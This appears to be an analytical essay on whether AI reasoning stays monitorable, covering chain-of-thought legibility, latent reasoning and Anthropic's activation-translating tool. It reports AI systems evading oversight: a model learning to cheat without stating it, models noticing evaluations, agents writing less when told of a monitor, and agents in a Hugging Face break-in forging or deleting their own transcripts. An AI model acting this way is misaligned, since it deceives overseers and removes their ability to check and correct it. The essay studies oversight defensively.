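The outlook was better in March 2026. OpenAI had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, and called this good news because the models would probably be bad at hiding things too. Larger models were somewhat better at this control, but further training and longer reasoning made models worse at it. On that evidence, the trend towards longer reasoning would have kept models' reasoning readable.

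By November the company had changed its forecast. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two abilities that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some design changes. The second can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, and with training on model-generated text. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

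If they are right, the problem comes with progress itself, because better text prediction is the main aim of the first stage of training, and no company will give it up to keep its models legible. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading company to publish its own figures. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that called visible reasoning fragile, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

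A change of design could end visible reasoning altogether. With "latent reasoning", a model would do all its reasoning in its internal state and write only the answer. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), and they disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

Those who expect visible reasoning to remain useful have two good arguments. The first is that hard tasks still need it. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal one line of reasoning inside text about something else, so the model may be able to hide only what it can do with little or no writing. Forty minutes of competition maths is a lot to do without writing, but planning to take over a company's servers would take much more reasoning. The need to write protects overseers only if the model has to write down the incriminating part. A model could write out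 the file names and times it needs to track without writing down its purpose.

The second argument is that developers can train models to make their reasoning readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, and the reasoning became more readable in all three. Their method doesn't use a monitor during training. This matters because, in an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025, penalising a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat taught it to go on cheating without mentioning it. Nobody has yet shown that the method can keep working over several generations of stronger models.

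For now, the better evidence suggests that people can still oversee these systems, but that doing so is becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats AI monitors as a core part of oversight, but AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Translating internal activity into text

If models write less down, overseers can try to read what happens inside them. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader, much like the angles in a Wi-Fi report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from the AI company Anthropic that translates them. It has two parts, which both begin as copies of the model under study:

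1. The first part receives a list of activations and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The second part receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original list.
3. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description can be used to reconstruct the activations well only if it carries information about them. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although it hadn't written this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

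The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or clear, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, the two parts could converge on a phrase that helps the second part reconstruct the numbers but misleads a person. A fluent false description would be worse than none, just as a cloud of radar dots reassured people who would have been better off with no picture.

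The best check is a trial with a known answer, in which researchers train a fault into a model and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. In one such test, AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the faulty model's training data. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, just as falls staged by healthy staff are a poor guide to real falls.

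Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards tools like these. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because written reasoning may become less informative, Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

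### How far the comparison with sensors goes

An overseer who reads a translation of a model's activations depends on an instrument, as the police officer with a gait alert does. Neither can perceive the original signal, but both can reasonably rely on the instrument if it has been tested on cases with known answers and they can check it against a source that doesn't share its errors. AISI lists the model's internal activity, reasoning, actions and messages to other systems as places to look. An alarm from one is much stronger evidence if another confirms it.

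It is hard, however, to judge how independent a monitor is of the model it checks. Anthropic's translator starts as a copy of the model it translates, and companies often use one of their own models to monitor another. Subliminal learning shows that models from the same starting point can pass on traits through text in which no reader can find them. This does not establish that they also share blind spots as monitors, but it would be prudent to use a monitor from a different model family as well.

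AI differs from sensing here because a model's developer has far more access than anyone who oversees a sensor. The woman outside the café can't record what the router does, and the radar echo that a care worker never saw is gone. The developer of an AI model can store every activation, run the same input again, change one detail and see what happens. If a process in the model is hidden, the developer can still examine it once someone finds a way to read it.

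Even when these numbers are stored, people still have to interpret them, and the tools for doing so are new. If a model produces 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token, a task of 50,000 tokens would yield 50 billion numbers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from a message board the agents had used. According to Henry, the reports don't mention anyone examining the main model's internal activity, and METR couldn't query that model at all. Henry concludes that no one read the model's activity, which doesn't show that reading it was impossible. That is fair, but Henry also grants that existing tools struggle with long tasks by autonomous agents, so better access might not have revealed much.

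The developer is also the only one with access. A company whose servers an agent has attacked, or a regulator investigating the attack, depends on what the developer chooses or is obliged to hand over. The comparison with the passer-by fits them quite well. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and this will affect outsiders first, because they can't contest an explanation they can't check.

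The other difference, which favours the AI system, is that a model may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings suggest that someone is watching, whereas a body reflects radio waves in the same way whether or not anyone is recording them. 凤凰网 reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told about a monitor. During the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to forge or delete their own transcripts. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

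Sensors raise this problem only when people know about them and conform. With AI, the overseer is the one observing and so has a reason to watch unnoticed. Reading activations is therefore attractive, partly because a model that writes less under observation still has to compute its answer. A model might eventually learn to alter its activations too, especially if developers trained it against a monitor that reads them. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping some monitors out of training.
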